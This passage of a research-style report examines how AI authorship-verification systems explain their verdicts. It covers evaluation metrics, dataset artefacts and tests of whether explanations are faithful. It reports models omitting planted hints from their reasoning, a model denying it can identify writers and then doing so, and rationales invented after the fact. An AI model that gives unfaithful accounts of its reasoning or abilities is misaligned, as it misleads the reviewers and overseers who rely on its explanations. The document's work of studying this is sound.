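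Ramnath and colleagues tried dropping the punctuation field because around 60% to 70% of its labels in the training data were MAYBE, not because its details were unreliable. Accuracy fell on all three collections. They infer that the field gives the model information it needs even when the label is indecisive. If so, the comments with the least reliable details help make the verdicts more accurate, which is a problem for a reviewer who would like to ignore them.

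Some of CAVE's errors probably came from its teacher, GPT-4-Turbo. The researchers checked 60 of the teacher's training explanations by hand and found invented details about punctuation in 10 and factual errors of various kinds in 16. CONS-R-L could not remove such explanations, because an invented parenthesis does not change the label count.

The label-fit column covers both whether a comment agrees with its label and whether it is strong evidence for that label. The field for any other aspect has the most approved details but the fewest approved labels, apparently because CAVE often labelled a difference in subject as NO. Such a comment does agree with its label, so the annotators were objecting to weak evidence, not a contradiction. In the sample evaluation that the annotators received as guidance, three of the eight comments have no label as printed, yet all three get full marks for label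 fit.

Checking what an explanation leaves out is harder still. Ramnath and colleagues looked at some of the blog pairs that PromptAV got right and CAVE got wrong. They found that the two systems sometimes picked out different acronyms and idioms from the same texts and so reached different verdicts, though both lists could be accurate. The researchers say even human evaluators find it hard to tell whether an explanation has missed an important similarity or difference.

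Checking an explanation against measurements is easier to automate than checking it against prose. *NotAI.AI* (2026) describes a detector of AI-generated text in which a language model writes the explanation from recorded feature values, and two other models judge whether the explanation reports those values properly. One judge passed 98.8% of 500 explanations for giving the direction of each feature's effect correctly, and the other passed 95.4%. The judges agreed with each other 94.9% of the time, but two judges with those pass rates would agree about 94% of the time by chance. Their agreement corrected for chance was 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They mostly disagreed about which explanations were wrong, so an analyst could not rely on either judge to find the wrong ones.

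### Cues that a single pair hides

The annotators also caught a problem that none of these checks would reveal if applied to only one pair. The Fanfiction documents all had double quotation marks in place of apostrophes, as in *it"s* for *it's*, and CAVE treated this as a sign that the same person had written both documents in a pair. It did the same with the odd word "urlLink", which appeared in some of the blog posts.

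Neither "urlLink" nor the doubling of quotation marks was a habit of the writers. The people who assembled the blog collection explain on their web page, *The Blog Authorship Corpus*, that they stripped out the formatting and put the label "urllink" wherever a post had a link. Ramnath and colleagues had guessed that the label came from the blogging platform. The origin of the doubled quotation marks is less certain. The Fanfiction texts come from a 2020 competition, and Kestemont, Manjavacas and colleagues write in *Overview of the Cross-Domain Authorship Verification Task at PAN 2020* (2020) that they standardised the punctuation "to avoid textual artifacts". That step may have doubled the quotation marks, though a later stage of processing could equally have done so.

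A little arithmetic shows why the cue is so convincing in a single pair. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the writers in a collection have some habit and show it in everything they write. Two texts by one author then share the habit with probability $p$, and two texts by different authors with probability $p^2$. The habit is therefore

$$\frac{p}{p^2}=\frac{1}{p}$$

times as likely to appear in both texts if they have the same author. A reviewer who thinks one writer in a thousand types *it"s* will treat the shared habit as very strong evidence, with a ratio of 1,000. In a collection where every document has it, $p$ is 1, the ratio is 1, and the habit is no evidence at all. The reviewer can see from the pair that both texts have the habit but has to estimate $p$ from experience of ordinary writing, which in this case is badly misleading. The annotators could correct the estimate because they had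 read many pairs. CAVE judges each pair in isolation, just as a reviewer with a single case does.

An explanation that cites the quotation marks would pass all the earlier checks. The marks are in both texts, the description is correct, the label YES fits, and CONS-R-L counts it towards the verdict. The researchers' sample evaluation contains a similar lapse. Only one post in that pair contains "urlLink". CAVE wrote that this post uses "URL" as an abbreviation while the other has no abbreviations, and labelled the field NO. The sample evaluation gives this comment full marks in all three respects. The two authors were different, so the bad reason supported the right answer by chance.

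An official or a police analyst could face the same problem when an email program alters apostrophes or a website inserts its own tags. The remedy is to look at other people's texts from the same source. If those texts contain the same oddity, the reviewer should disregard it, however striking it looks in the disputed pair.

### Ratings and resemblance to a model answer

Hu and colleagues had three evaluators rate InstructAV's explanations for 100 examples from each collection, on a scale from 1 to 5, for relevance to the texts, reasonableness and persuasiveness. The evaluators also rated the explanations InstructAV was trained on, which ChatGPT had written after being told the right answer. The table gives the range of average ratings across film reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews.

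| Source of the explanation | Relevance | Reasonableness | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, told the answer | 4.42–4.66 | 4.12–4.44 | 4.22–4.65 |
| InstructAV | 4.24–4.48 | 3.98–4.32 | 4.03–4.36 |
| PromptAV with GPT-4 | 3.67–3.92 | 3.22–3.87 | 3.27–3.56 |

InstructAV clearly beats PromptAV. Hu and colleagues also take ChatGPT's first place as support for using its explanations as the standard. But persuasiveness is the same thing as plausibility, and ChatGPT, which wrote the most plausible explanations in the study, had been given the verdicts and did not have to work them out. Its high ratings show that a language model can argue convincingly for a conclusion it is given, and a reviewer should expect it to do the same for a wrong conclusion.

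The researchers also compared InstructAV's accuracy on the best-rated and worst-rated quarters of its explanations. It was right on 92% against 88% of the film reviews, 80% against 68% of the tweets and 84% against 72% of the Yelp reviews. Each quarter contained 25 of 100 examples, so these gaps amount to one, three and three verdicts. Across all three datasets, the verdict was right for 64 of the 75 best-rated explanations and 57 of the 75 worst-rated, a difference that could easily be chance. These results therefore do not establish that a reviewer could use explanation quality to decide which verdicts to trust. Even if the difference is real, about one in seven of the best-rated explanations accompanied a wrong verdict. Hu and colleagues describe the ratings as a high-level check that the explanations are coherent and match the texts, rather than a full assessment of the writers' features.

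The automatic test measures how closely an explanation resembles the one ChatGPT wrote for the same pair of texts. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in single words, ROUGE-2 the overlap in pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both explanations, with gaps allowed. BERTScore compares embeddings of the words, so synonyms can count as similar. On film reviews, InstructAV scored 0.689 on ROUGE-1 and 0.434 on ROUGE-2, while PromptAV with GPT-4 scored 0.496 and 0.193. Their BERTScores were much closer, at 0.907 and 0.861.

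Suppose the reference is "Both texts use parentheses and commas". The sentence "Both texts use semicolons and commas" shares five of its six words and gets a ROUGE-1 of 0.83, even if neither text has a semicolon. "Each writer puts asides in brackets" means nearly the same thing as the reference but scores 0. The reference may also be wrong, since the keyword search that filtered ChatGPT's explanations did not check whether the texts contain parentheses.

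A high score shows that InstructAV learned to write like its teacher, as it was trained to do. PromptAV had no such training and follows a different list of headings, so it was bound to look less similar. The scores are much weaker evidence that the explanations are right. InstructAV's ROUGE-1 was higher on Yelp reviews, at 0.716, than on film reviews, although its verdicts on the Yelp reviews were far less accurate. Roughly three in ten of the Yelp explanations must have accompanied the wrong verdict, yet on average they still resembled references written for the right one. Most of the resemblance presumably comes from headings and stock phrases such as "both texts use a mix of compound and simple sentences".

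Scoring against one reference also assumes that there is one right set of reasons. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) gives evidence against this from the related task of telling human from AI writing. It compared explanations by Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, three of the strongest current models. On documents written entirely by people, any two of the models gave the same verdict at least 99% of the time, but their overlap on the decisive points was only 0.57 to 0.72, where 1 is complete overlap. If authorship verification is similar, a verifier could score lower for citing a sound reason that ChatGPT did not give.

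## Controlling length and detail

A CAVE explanation always has eight comments, but nothing limits their length, so a reviewer could get eight short remarks about one pair of texts and eight paragraphs about the next. Ramnath and colleagues specify no word count in their prompts for CAVE, chain-of-thought, or PromptAV.

A developer who wants more control can limit the number of words or features shown, or show a short version and let the reviewer open the rest on request. CAVE controls only the number of features, and it always covers exactly eight, so it comments on acronyms even when neither text has any. The OBLIQ-Bench prompt comes closer to a word limit because it specifies one brief observation per candidate, but it does not define "brief". Systems that count features, such as Gram2vec, can easily list only the largest few, and IXAM, an interactive tool for exploring embedding models,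 lets the analyst choose what to open.

Ramnath and colleagues' comparison of CAVE with the other two prompts doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the three prompts also differ in the content and format they require.

### What a short list of features leaves out

Some similarity scores are sums to which each feature adds or subtracts an amount. Cosine similarity is one of them, since it equals

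$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

with one term per feature. For the texts at (4, 1) and (1, 4) in the toy system that counts commas and semicolons, each feature contributes 4/17 to the score of 8/17. A contribution can be negative if the system measures features against the average writer. This happens when one text has more commas than average and the other has fewer.

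Suppose six features contribute +0.20, +0.12, +0.08, +0.04, −0.10 and −0.06 to a pair's score. The score is 0.28, and the threshold for "same author" is 0.25. An explanation that lists only the three strongest supporting features shows contributions that add up to 0.40. The reviewer would think the pair had cleared the threshold by 0.15, when it had cleared it by 0.03, and wouldn't know that two features pointed to different authors.

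It is better to list the three largest contributions in either direction, but that list doesn't add up to the score either.

| Features listed | Listed total | Omitted support | Omitted contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three strongest supporting | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Three largest in either direction | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| All six | 0.28 | 0 | 0 |

Let $s$ be the score, $L$ the listed total, $P$ the omitted support and $Q$ the size of the omitted contrary evidence. Then

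$$s = L + P - Q$$

A short list should therefore come with $P$, $Q$ and the number of omitted features. The difference between $P$ and $Q$ is not enough, because 1.50 of omitted support and 1.50 of omitted contrary evidence would cancel to zero. The number of features matters because tiny contributions add up. Kiefer and colleagues' system for German has more than 4,000 features, and 4,000 contributions of 0.0001 would total 0.40, as much as the three strongest features in the example.

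The same quantities show whether a list is long enough to justify the verdict. Suppose a sceptical reviewer counts the omitted support as zero but accepts all the contrary evidence. The score is then $s-P$, and with a threshold of $t$ the verdict "same author" survives only if

$$P \le s - t$$

The omitted support must not exceed the margin by which the pair passed. In the example, the margin is 0.03 and even the weakest supporting feature contributes 0.04, so the explanation must list all four supporting features. If the threshold were 0.20, the margin would be 0.08, and the four largest contributions in either direction would be enough. For a "different authors" verdict, the omitted contrary evidence $Q$ must be smaller than $t-s$.

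A fixed "top three" list is thus least adequate for borderline pairs, which reviewers most need to examine. An analyst with thousands of pairs would do better with short lists for clear cases and long ones for pairs near the threshold.

### Why prose has no remainder to report

None of this works for a rationale. The sentence "both writers use semicolons" has no number attached, so nobody can calculate how much of the case is missing when a model leaves it out. There is also no fixed set of possible remarks, so if a model names three similarities, the reader can't tell whether it found only three or left out ten. The reader also couldn't check a statement that the model had omitted some minor differences. Ramnath and colleagues say they did not train CAVE for completeness, and that completeness has no comprehensive definition even for explanations of multiple-choice answers, a simpler task.

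With CAVE's labels, a shortened explanation can give a partial account of what it leaves out. CAVE's explanation for the two film reviews had four NO labels, two YES and two MAYBE. A version that showed only three of the NO comments would make the evidence look unanimous. Adding "not shown: one NO, two YES, two MAYBE" would correct that impression. The tally also gives some indication of uncertainty. In the explanations GPT-4-Turbo wrote to train CAVE, the share of MAYBE labels rose as the score got closer to 0.5, with correlations between 0.60 and 0.80 on the three collections. But the tally doesn't show how much each feature influenced the verdict.

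Hiding the seemingly inconclusive fields labelled MAYBE would shorten the form, but it would also remove most of the comments on punctuation, which are the easiest to check, and keep nearly all the vague ones about tone. In the training explanations, most of the punctuation labels were MAYBE, compared with only 5% to 7% of the labels for writing style and tone. Punctuation is also the field where the annotators most often found fault with CAVE's details, so the shortened explanation would look more reliable partly because it would omit some mistakes that a reader could have caught.

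### Asking for fewer words

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had three language models explain their answers to quiz questions. They gave no instruction about length for one set of explanations and told the models to use as few words as possible for another. The table gives the median word counts.

| Model and questions | No length instruction | As few words as possible |
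|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 115 | 34 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 64 | 24 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 95 | 24 |

Even these older models responded to the instruction, writing 62% to 75% fewer words. The instruction didn't specify a word count, so the result doesn't show whether a model told to write 50 words will write 50. A developer doesn't have to rely on the model for this, because a program can count the words and prompt the model again if there are too many.

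Cutting the text off at the length limit would be a mistake with CAVE and PromptAV, because either could lose its conclusion. CAVE writes its score and verdict last, and PromptAV ends with its score. InstructAV puts its verdict first, so it would lose only the later reasons.

Asking a model for a shorter explanation can also change its argument. Steyvers and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to say it was unsure when explaining its answer to a physics question about two carts that collide and stick together. The short explanation gives a reason for doubt, that the carts may have different velocities before and after the collision. The long one also starts with a doubt but ends by stating that the carts would have the same velocity, the answer the model had claimed to be unsure about.

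If a model writes its comments before its verdict, shortening the comments might also change the verdict. The evidence from authorship verification is indirect and mixed. CAVE became less accurate when Ramnath and colleagues removed the punctuation field from its training data, but GPT-5 did better on German texts when Kiefer and colleagues didn't ask it to analyse the style. It is probably safer to let the system write its usual explanation and shorten only what the reviewer sees. The verdict then stays the same, and the full explanation remains available if someone challenges the verdict.

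### Longer explanations make people more confident

Steyvers and colleagues tested how these explanations affect readers. They showed each of 179 people in the United States 40 questions, together with a model's answer and its explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was correct. The explanations came in three lengths and expressed three levels of confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure"), which made nine types. The shortest explanations gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am not sure the answer is [B]", and had a median length of nine words. Each participant saw a question only once, but across participants every question appeared about equally often with each type of explanation, so that long explanations would not tend to accompany easier questions.

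People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer. The Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if there is a difference than if there is none, was 25 for long against short explanations and over 100 for short explanations against the bare sentence. This is strong evidence of a difference, but it doesn't show how large the difference is, because even a small effect can produce a large Bayes factor.

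The extra confidence did not come with better judgement. Steyvers and colleagues measured judgement with the AUC, here the probability that a participant rated a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare sentence; guessing would give 0.5. The Bayes factor was 0.23, so the data were about four times as probable if length made no difference to judgement. The researchers conclude that people read the explanations shallowly and took length as a sign of accuracy. They add that people tend to prefer long explanations, so a model trained on human preferences may learn to write overly convincing text.

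This is another reason to be careful with the ratings Hu and colleagues collected for InstructAV. InstructAV's explanations covered more headings than PromptAV's, so if they were also longer, some of their advantage in persuasiveness may have come from length.

The models' explanations left out useful information about how likely their answers were to be right. In a separate experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations and told right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.59 or 0.60, depending on the model. The probability that each model internally assigned to its answer had an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78. Steyvers and colleagues then went back to the main experiment and kept only the ratings where the explanation's wording matched this probability, such as "I am not sure" for an answer with a low one. People told right answers from wrong ones better in this subset. This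 was a simulation, since nobody saw a whole set of matched explanations, but it suggests that one sentence that accurately reflects the model's confidence can help a reviewer more than another paragraph of reasons.

Judging the model better did not help participants answer the multiple-choice questions better. Most knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with the right one. Verification might be different because it has only two possible answers, so a reviewer who correctly distrusts "same author" knows that the right answer is "different authors".

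Another, possibly more important, difference between the quiz experiments and authorship review is that a reviewer can check the explanation against both texts, while a participant who didn't know physics had nothing to check it against. A longer explanation that quotes phrases gives the reviewer more to check. That could help in a way that adding more physics did not, though presumably only if reviewers look the phrases up. If they go by length, as the quiz participants seem to have done, eight full fields will make a wrong verdict from CAVE more convincing than a bare NO would.

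### Leaving the reader something to do

A CAVE explanation could show the verdict and the eight labels, and open a comment only when the reviewer clicks its label. This seems to avoid the choice between too much detail and too little, but it lets the reviewer decide what to leave out. Someone who already believes that two people wrote the film reviews may open only the four NO comments. The eight labels should therefore always stay visible, so that the reviewer at least sees that two of them are YES.

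*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) argues that interactive detail without an underlying structure can confuse or overwhelm people and lead them to misread the system. It recommends choosing explanations that fit together and guiding the reader through them. Adding more kinds of explanation does not solve the problem by itself, because showing two kinds together can do harm, as a later section reports.

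Some researchers leave things out on purpose to make people think. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) note that people often accept an AI system's suggestion when it is wrong, which is called overreliance, and that adding an explanation doesn't seem to prevent this. They tested three "cognitive forcing" designs, which make people engage with the explanation before accepting the advice. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced overreliance compared with two simpler ways of showing explanations.

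*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), by De Jong and colleagues at Aalborg University, applies this idea to the amount of explanation. It proposes partial explanations as a way to reduce overreliance. In authorship verification, a partial explanation might direct the reviewer to compare how the two texts join their clauses without giving the result, so the reviewer would have to go back to the texts to find it.

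A partial explanation could be as short as a list of the three strongest features, but it would work differently. The list saves the reviewer effort and looks finished, so the reviewer has no prompt to look for contrary evidence. A partial explanation is obviously unfinished and helps only if the reviewer does the remaining work, which some people are more willing to do than others. Psychologists call this trait need for cognition, which Cau (2025) describes as the tendency to engage in and enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues found that, on average, cognitive forcing helped people more if they had a higher need for cognition. A forensic linguist might welcome being told only where to look, while a tired administrator might ignore the instruction and accept the verdict.

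However, a full list of features is not a proven alternative for the administrator. Cau describes the evidence as inconclusive on whether explanations that list features make people more accurate and whether they reduce overreliance.

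## Testing whether a written explanation gives the model's actual basis

As in the landlord example, a rationale can be true of both texts without giving the basis of the verdict. To see how to test for this, suppose a company receives two anonymous complaints.

> Text C: The new rota is a shambles (again). Half of us only found out on Friday, and the office won't pick up the phone (surprise, surprise).
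>
> Text D: They moved the night shifts (again) without asking anyone. I rang the office twice and got the answering machine (obviously).

A language model compares two complaints and scores the pair at 0.84, where any score above 0.6 means "same author". It explains that both writers put sarcastic asides in brackets, which is true. But both complaints are also about shift changes and an office that nobody can reach by phone. If the model relied on this shared subject matter instead, it may have mistaken two angry colleagues for the same author.

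### What a model may use without mentioning it

Shared subject matter is the most obvious basis that an explanation might omit. CAVE's explanations sometimes cited it, which lets a reviewer discount it. Prompts such as LIP could make this harder because they tell the model to disregard topic, and the model may stop mentioning topic but still use it. Explanations may also omit oddities of a document collection that influence the model's decisions. The annotators discovered the doubled quotation marks in the Fanfiction texts partly because CAVE's explanations cited them. Another model could learn to use such marks but write about tone instead.

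A model may also recognise the writer. In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper, in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, described pasting her unpublished drafts into Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and asking who wrote them. It named her from 125 words of a political column, and also from a school progress report, a film review, part of a fantasy novel and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. She got the same result for the column on a friend's computer and without the chat interface, so the model probably did not get her name from her account details.

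The models' reasons were much worse than their answers. Claude's reason in the case of Piper's film review was that effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good, famously love the film, which Piper doubts. ChatGPT also identified her from the college essay, reasoning that the writer would clearly end up explaining complex policy ideas for a living. Piper calls the justifications "often absolute nonsense" and thinks the models made them up afterwards to account for stylistic tics they can't describe.

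That diagnosis is plausible, but she didn't test it by changing the drafts to see which features mattered. She also concedes that the college essay mentions competitive debating, which may have revealed her identity. Her case still shows that a correct answer can come with a bad reason.

Piper's task was attribution, but a verifier could use the same ability to recognise the author of each complaint and compare the two names. Its rationale could then describe the brackets accurately without mentioning either name. Asking the model whether it can recognise people is not a reliable safeguard. *Claude knows who you are* (Stevens, 2026), an informal replication, reports that Claude tends to respond that it can't do the task and then names Stevens from a newly written passage about a jiu-jitsu move. His prompt claimed that Claude had succeeded before, but he couldn't get Claude to name him using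 that part of the prompt alone.

A model is less likely to recognize writers who have published little. Claude failed to identify Piper's friends who don't publish under their own names, but for one of them it guessed two other members of the same chat group. Piper thinks friends pick up each other's habits. If so, a verifier could also mistake two friends for one author.

### Reasons written before the verdict

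CAVE and PromptAV, unlike InstructAV, write their reasons before the verdict. The reasons can therefore influence the verdict, but the order doesn't show that they do. By the time a model starts writing its reasons, it has already processed both texts, and its internal state may favour one answer so strongly that nothing it writes will change the verdict.

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested how much Claude models' answers depended on their written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased it, and found that its effect on the answer varied substantially between tasks (described in Young, *Lie to Me*, 2026). *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes work by Lewis-Lim and colleagues on when reasoning guides an answer and when it only describes one the model has already reached.

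Anyone who runs CAVE could try the same thing by stopping it after the punctuation comment, making it give a verdict, and repeating this after each of the other seven comments. If the verdict is the same every time, the later comments probably did not produce it. They could also change one label from YES to NO and let the model finish the form.

Even if changing the comments changes the verdict, something unstated may have determined which comments the model wrote. For example, the shared subject of the two complaints could lead the model to look for similarities, and so to mention the brackets but not that only one writer uses "I". A reviewer who reads only the form couldn't see that the subject had shaped the comments, and through them the verdict.

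There is also some evidence that whether an explanation comes before or after the answer matters little to a reader. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave judge models a language model's answer to a yes/no trivia question and asked them to predict its answer to an altered question. Explanations written before the answer raised a weaker judge's accuracy by 30 percentage points on average, and those written afterwards raised it by 32. For a stronger judge, the gains were 15 and 16 points.

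### Four tests on one pair

The first test is to edit the feature that the explanation cites and run the model again. In Text D, this means removing the brackets, so that the text ends "and got the answering machine, obviously". Comparing scores is better than comparing verdicts, because a score can fall a long way without crossing the threshold.

The second test edits something the explanation doesn't cite. Text D keeps its brackets but becomes a complaint about school meals: "They changed the lunch menu (again) without asking anyone. I wrote to the school twice and got an automatic reply (obviously)."

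The table gives invented scores for three models that all write the same explanation about brackets.

| Version of Text D | Model that uses the subject | Model that uses the brackets | Model for which either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Brackets removed | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Subject changed | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Both changed | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

The first model's explanation is unfaithful. The brackets made almost no difference to the verdict, which depended on a subject that does not appear in the explanation. The second model's explanation passes both tests.

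The third model shows why testing one edit at a time is not enough. Its score barely changes if a tester removes only the brackets or changes only the subject. Only making both edits shows that the model uses both features, and that its explanation is therefore incomplete. A tester who only removed the brackets would wrongly conclude that the explanation's remark about them was made up.

A fall in the score is not conclusive either. Removing the brackets also changes the rhythm of the sentences and adds a comma, and it may make the text unusual in other ways that affect the score. The tester should therefore make other edits of about the same size, such as replacing "twice" with "two times", and check that they have less effect. Changing the subject has a similar problem, because it replaces words that may be part of someone's style. If the score does not fall when the subject changes, this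 rules out only the subject. The model might still have used the length of the texts or some feature nobody has thought of.

In the third test, the tester adds a cue to the prompt, such as "The personnel manager is sure that two different people wrote these", and checks whether the verdict changes to "different authors". If it does, and the explanation mentions only that one writer uses "I" and the other uses "us", the explanation has left out something that changed the verdict. If the explanation mentions the manager, it includes that cue but may still leave out the shared subject. If the verdict stays the same, the test gives little information, because there is no change to explain.

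Verification needs an extra control, which is to repeat the original prompt without the cue and count how often the verdict changes anyway. In a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that changes its answer at random will often pick an option other than the planted one. A verifier has only two answers, so every change of verdict agrees with the cue. Suppose the verdict changes for 25 pairs in 100 when the cue is present and for 5 in 100 when the tester repeats the original prompt. Then about 5 of the 25 changes probably had nothing to do with the manager, and leaving him out of those explanations was accurate.

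In the fourth test, a reader tries to predict the model's verdicts on altered pairs, first without the explanation and then with it. If the explanation gives the real basis of the verdict, the reader's predictions should be more accurate with it. A reader who believes the remark about brackets will predict that removing them changes the verdict and that changing the subject doesn't. Both predictions are wrong for the first model in the table and right for the second.

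Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turn this into a measure that they call normalized simulatability gain. If $A_0$ is the reader's accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ the accuracy with it, the measure is

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0}$$

This measure is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation achieves. If a reader gets 12 of 20 altered pairs right without the explanation and 15 with it, accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.75. That is a gain of 0.15 out of a possible 0.40, so the measure is 0.375. A negative value means that the explanation misled the reader.

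The result depends heavily on which altered pairs are used. If every version that loses its brackets also changes its subject, a reader who thinks the brackets matter will correctly predict the first model's verdicts, but for the wrong reason. Mayne and colleagues also warn against edits that produce unnatural inputs, and take their altered cases from real data. For authorship, this could mean replacing Text D with other real complaints, some by the same person and some not. These would be more realistic than edited texts, but they differ in many ways at once, which makes it harder to tell which difference affected the verdict.

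### How often models leave out a planted cue

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues introduced the planted cue as a test of written reasoning. According to Young, they added biasing cues to the prompt, such as worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern, or an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted towards the cue, but the step-by-step reasoning they wrote before answering never mentioned it.

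Later studies measured how often models omit this information. In 2025, Chen and colleagues added six kinds of hint to exam questions and looked at the cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and then with each hint, which always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%.

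These rates depend heavily on the method used to measure them. Young's figure of 69.7% comes from having Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method, which searched for key phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models, gave 82.6%. The results differed most for hints in which a Stanford professor favoured an answer, with 53.9% under the first method and 97.3% under the second. The key-phrase method would presumably count a remark that the professor's opinion is irrelevant as an acknowledgement, even if the model then chose the professor's answer.

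DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate also rose from 39% in the earlier study to 74.8% in Young's, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A reviewer therefore can't apply a single rate of unfaithfulness to a verifier. But both studies support the conclusion that omission is common, at least in models released up to early 2026.

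How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They most often acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules, such as an answer key obtained without permission (79.4%). They least often acknowledged a claim in the prompt that they had chosen the hinted answer in an earlier conversation (35.5%). The rate was also fairly low for the professor's opinion, which resembles what a university official might type without meaning to give a hint, such as "the tutor is certain that the student didn't write this". It would be sensible to keep such suspicions out of the prompt.

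Young also cites a more worrying result, which suggests that a model could rely on topic without saying so. Cornish and Rogers gave DeepSeek-R1 logic puzzles with hints, and it reported 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. In authorship verification, a shared topic often points to the right answer, like a helpful hint, so a model might seldom mention it if the same pattern holds.

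A reviewer may also see less than these researchers did, because they examined the reasoning a model produces before it answers, which some products hide or shorten. Young searched the reasoning and the final answers for keywords and found that about 87.5% of the reasoning acknowledged the hint, against 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young concludes that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. But the prompt told them to select exactly one answer, so many of the answers may have been too short to explain anything. A model asked for a full rationale might mention more.

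Mayne and colleagues raise a different problem with planted cues, which is that newer models follow them less often. The test therefore yields fewer cases to judge, and if a model ignores every cue, the test can't show whether its explanation would have mentioned a cue it had used. This is their main argument for measuring prediction instead.

### The punctuation field in CAVE

The closest thing to such a test for CAVE is an experiment in which Ramnath and colleagues removed the punctuation field. About 60% to 70% of the field's labels were MAYBE, yet the model they trained without it was less accurate on all three collections. They think the field supplies information or context that the model needs.

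The label was a definite YES or NO in roughly a third of the training explanations, and it may have been useful in those. A comment can also contain evidence that its label doesn't reflect. For example, "Both use commas, but only Text 1 uses hyphens" gives the model some information even if the label is MAYBE.

The model may instead benefit from writing the punctuation field, whatever it contains. Each extra word gives a language model more computation before it gives a verdict. Punctuation also comes first in the form, so removing it makes the model start with capitalisation, which may affect everything after it. The errors that the annotators found give this explanation some support, because if invented parentheses don't inform the verdict, something else about the field must be helping.

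The training data could also be responsible. GPT-4-Turbo produced its scores and verdicts with all eight fields present, so deleting one leaves seven comments attached to a conclusion that took account of eight. This mismatch may make the pattern harder to learn. The effect is probably small when the missing label is MAYBE. In the film-review example, leaving out the punctuation label lowers the average label value only from 0.375 to 0.357 and would not change the verdict.

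Finally, the drop may be due to chance. Ramnath and colleagues don't report its size, and they trained each model only once. If removing the field made no difference and each result was equally likely to go up or down, all three results would still fall one time in eight.

None of these readings can be ruled out, and none would show that the punctuation comment in a particular explanation influenced the verdict. The experiment compares two models with different training, so it is evidence about what helps a model learn. To test a single explanation, someone would have to keep the trained model unchanged, replace its punctuation comment with a false one, and see whether the verdict changes. Replacing the comment with irrelevant text of the same length would then help separate the effect of the comment's content from the benefit of writing more words.

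Nobody appears to have published such tests on authorship rationales, whether by replacing comments, editing the texts, planting cues or asking readers to predict verdicts. The measurements above come from exam questions, logic puzzles and trivia. An authorship verdict depends on many small writing habits rather than one decisive fact, so its basis might be harder for a model to describe, and the rates could be worse than those above.

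### Whether a language model's decision can be explained faithfully

Zeng and colleagues would regard most of this testing as unnecessary, since they hold that nobody can explain a language model's predictions faithfully. They argue that post-hoc explanations of neural networks come with no guarantee of faithfulness, and that asking a language model to list the features doesn't help, because the list is only more generated text and doesn't show how the model arrived at it. They therefore build their own system, described in a later section, around features that it counts in the texts.

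The argument shows that a rationale isn't guaranteed to give the model's actual basis. Some rationales may still be correct, and Zeng and colleagues report no experiment on that point. If the second model in the table writes that it relied on the brackets, and its score falls only when the brackets are removed, it would be strange to call the explanation unfaithful just because the model generated it as text.

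*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* has the best evidence that real explanations sometimes pass. Mayne and colleagues took 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets covering subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In most of the datasets, both cases were real records that differed in at most two features. They asked each of 18 models to decide one case and explain its decision, then had five other models predict its decision on the second case. Each model's explanations improved the predictions on average, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. Hong and Roth found that explanations also helped human participants predict answers to altered trivia questions.

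Explanations contain some information about how a model will behave, and Mayne and colleagues tested whether it comes from the model's own decision process. They replaced each explanation with one from a different company's model that had given the same answer, and the replacements worked nearly as well. Claude 4.5 models achieved 30.2% of the possible improvement with their own explanations and 28.0% with borrowed ones, and GPT-5 models achieved 35.9% and 31.7%. Models' own explanations had an advantage in all five model families, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But roughly nine-tenths of the benefit remained when the explanation came from another model. An explanation of the complaints might therefore help a reader mainly by listing what any capable model would notice, which is useful but gives little information about how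 one model made its decision.

About 6% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the second case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve. The principle was a reasonable justification for the first choice, and no one could have detected the problem from reading it.

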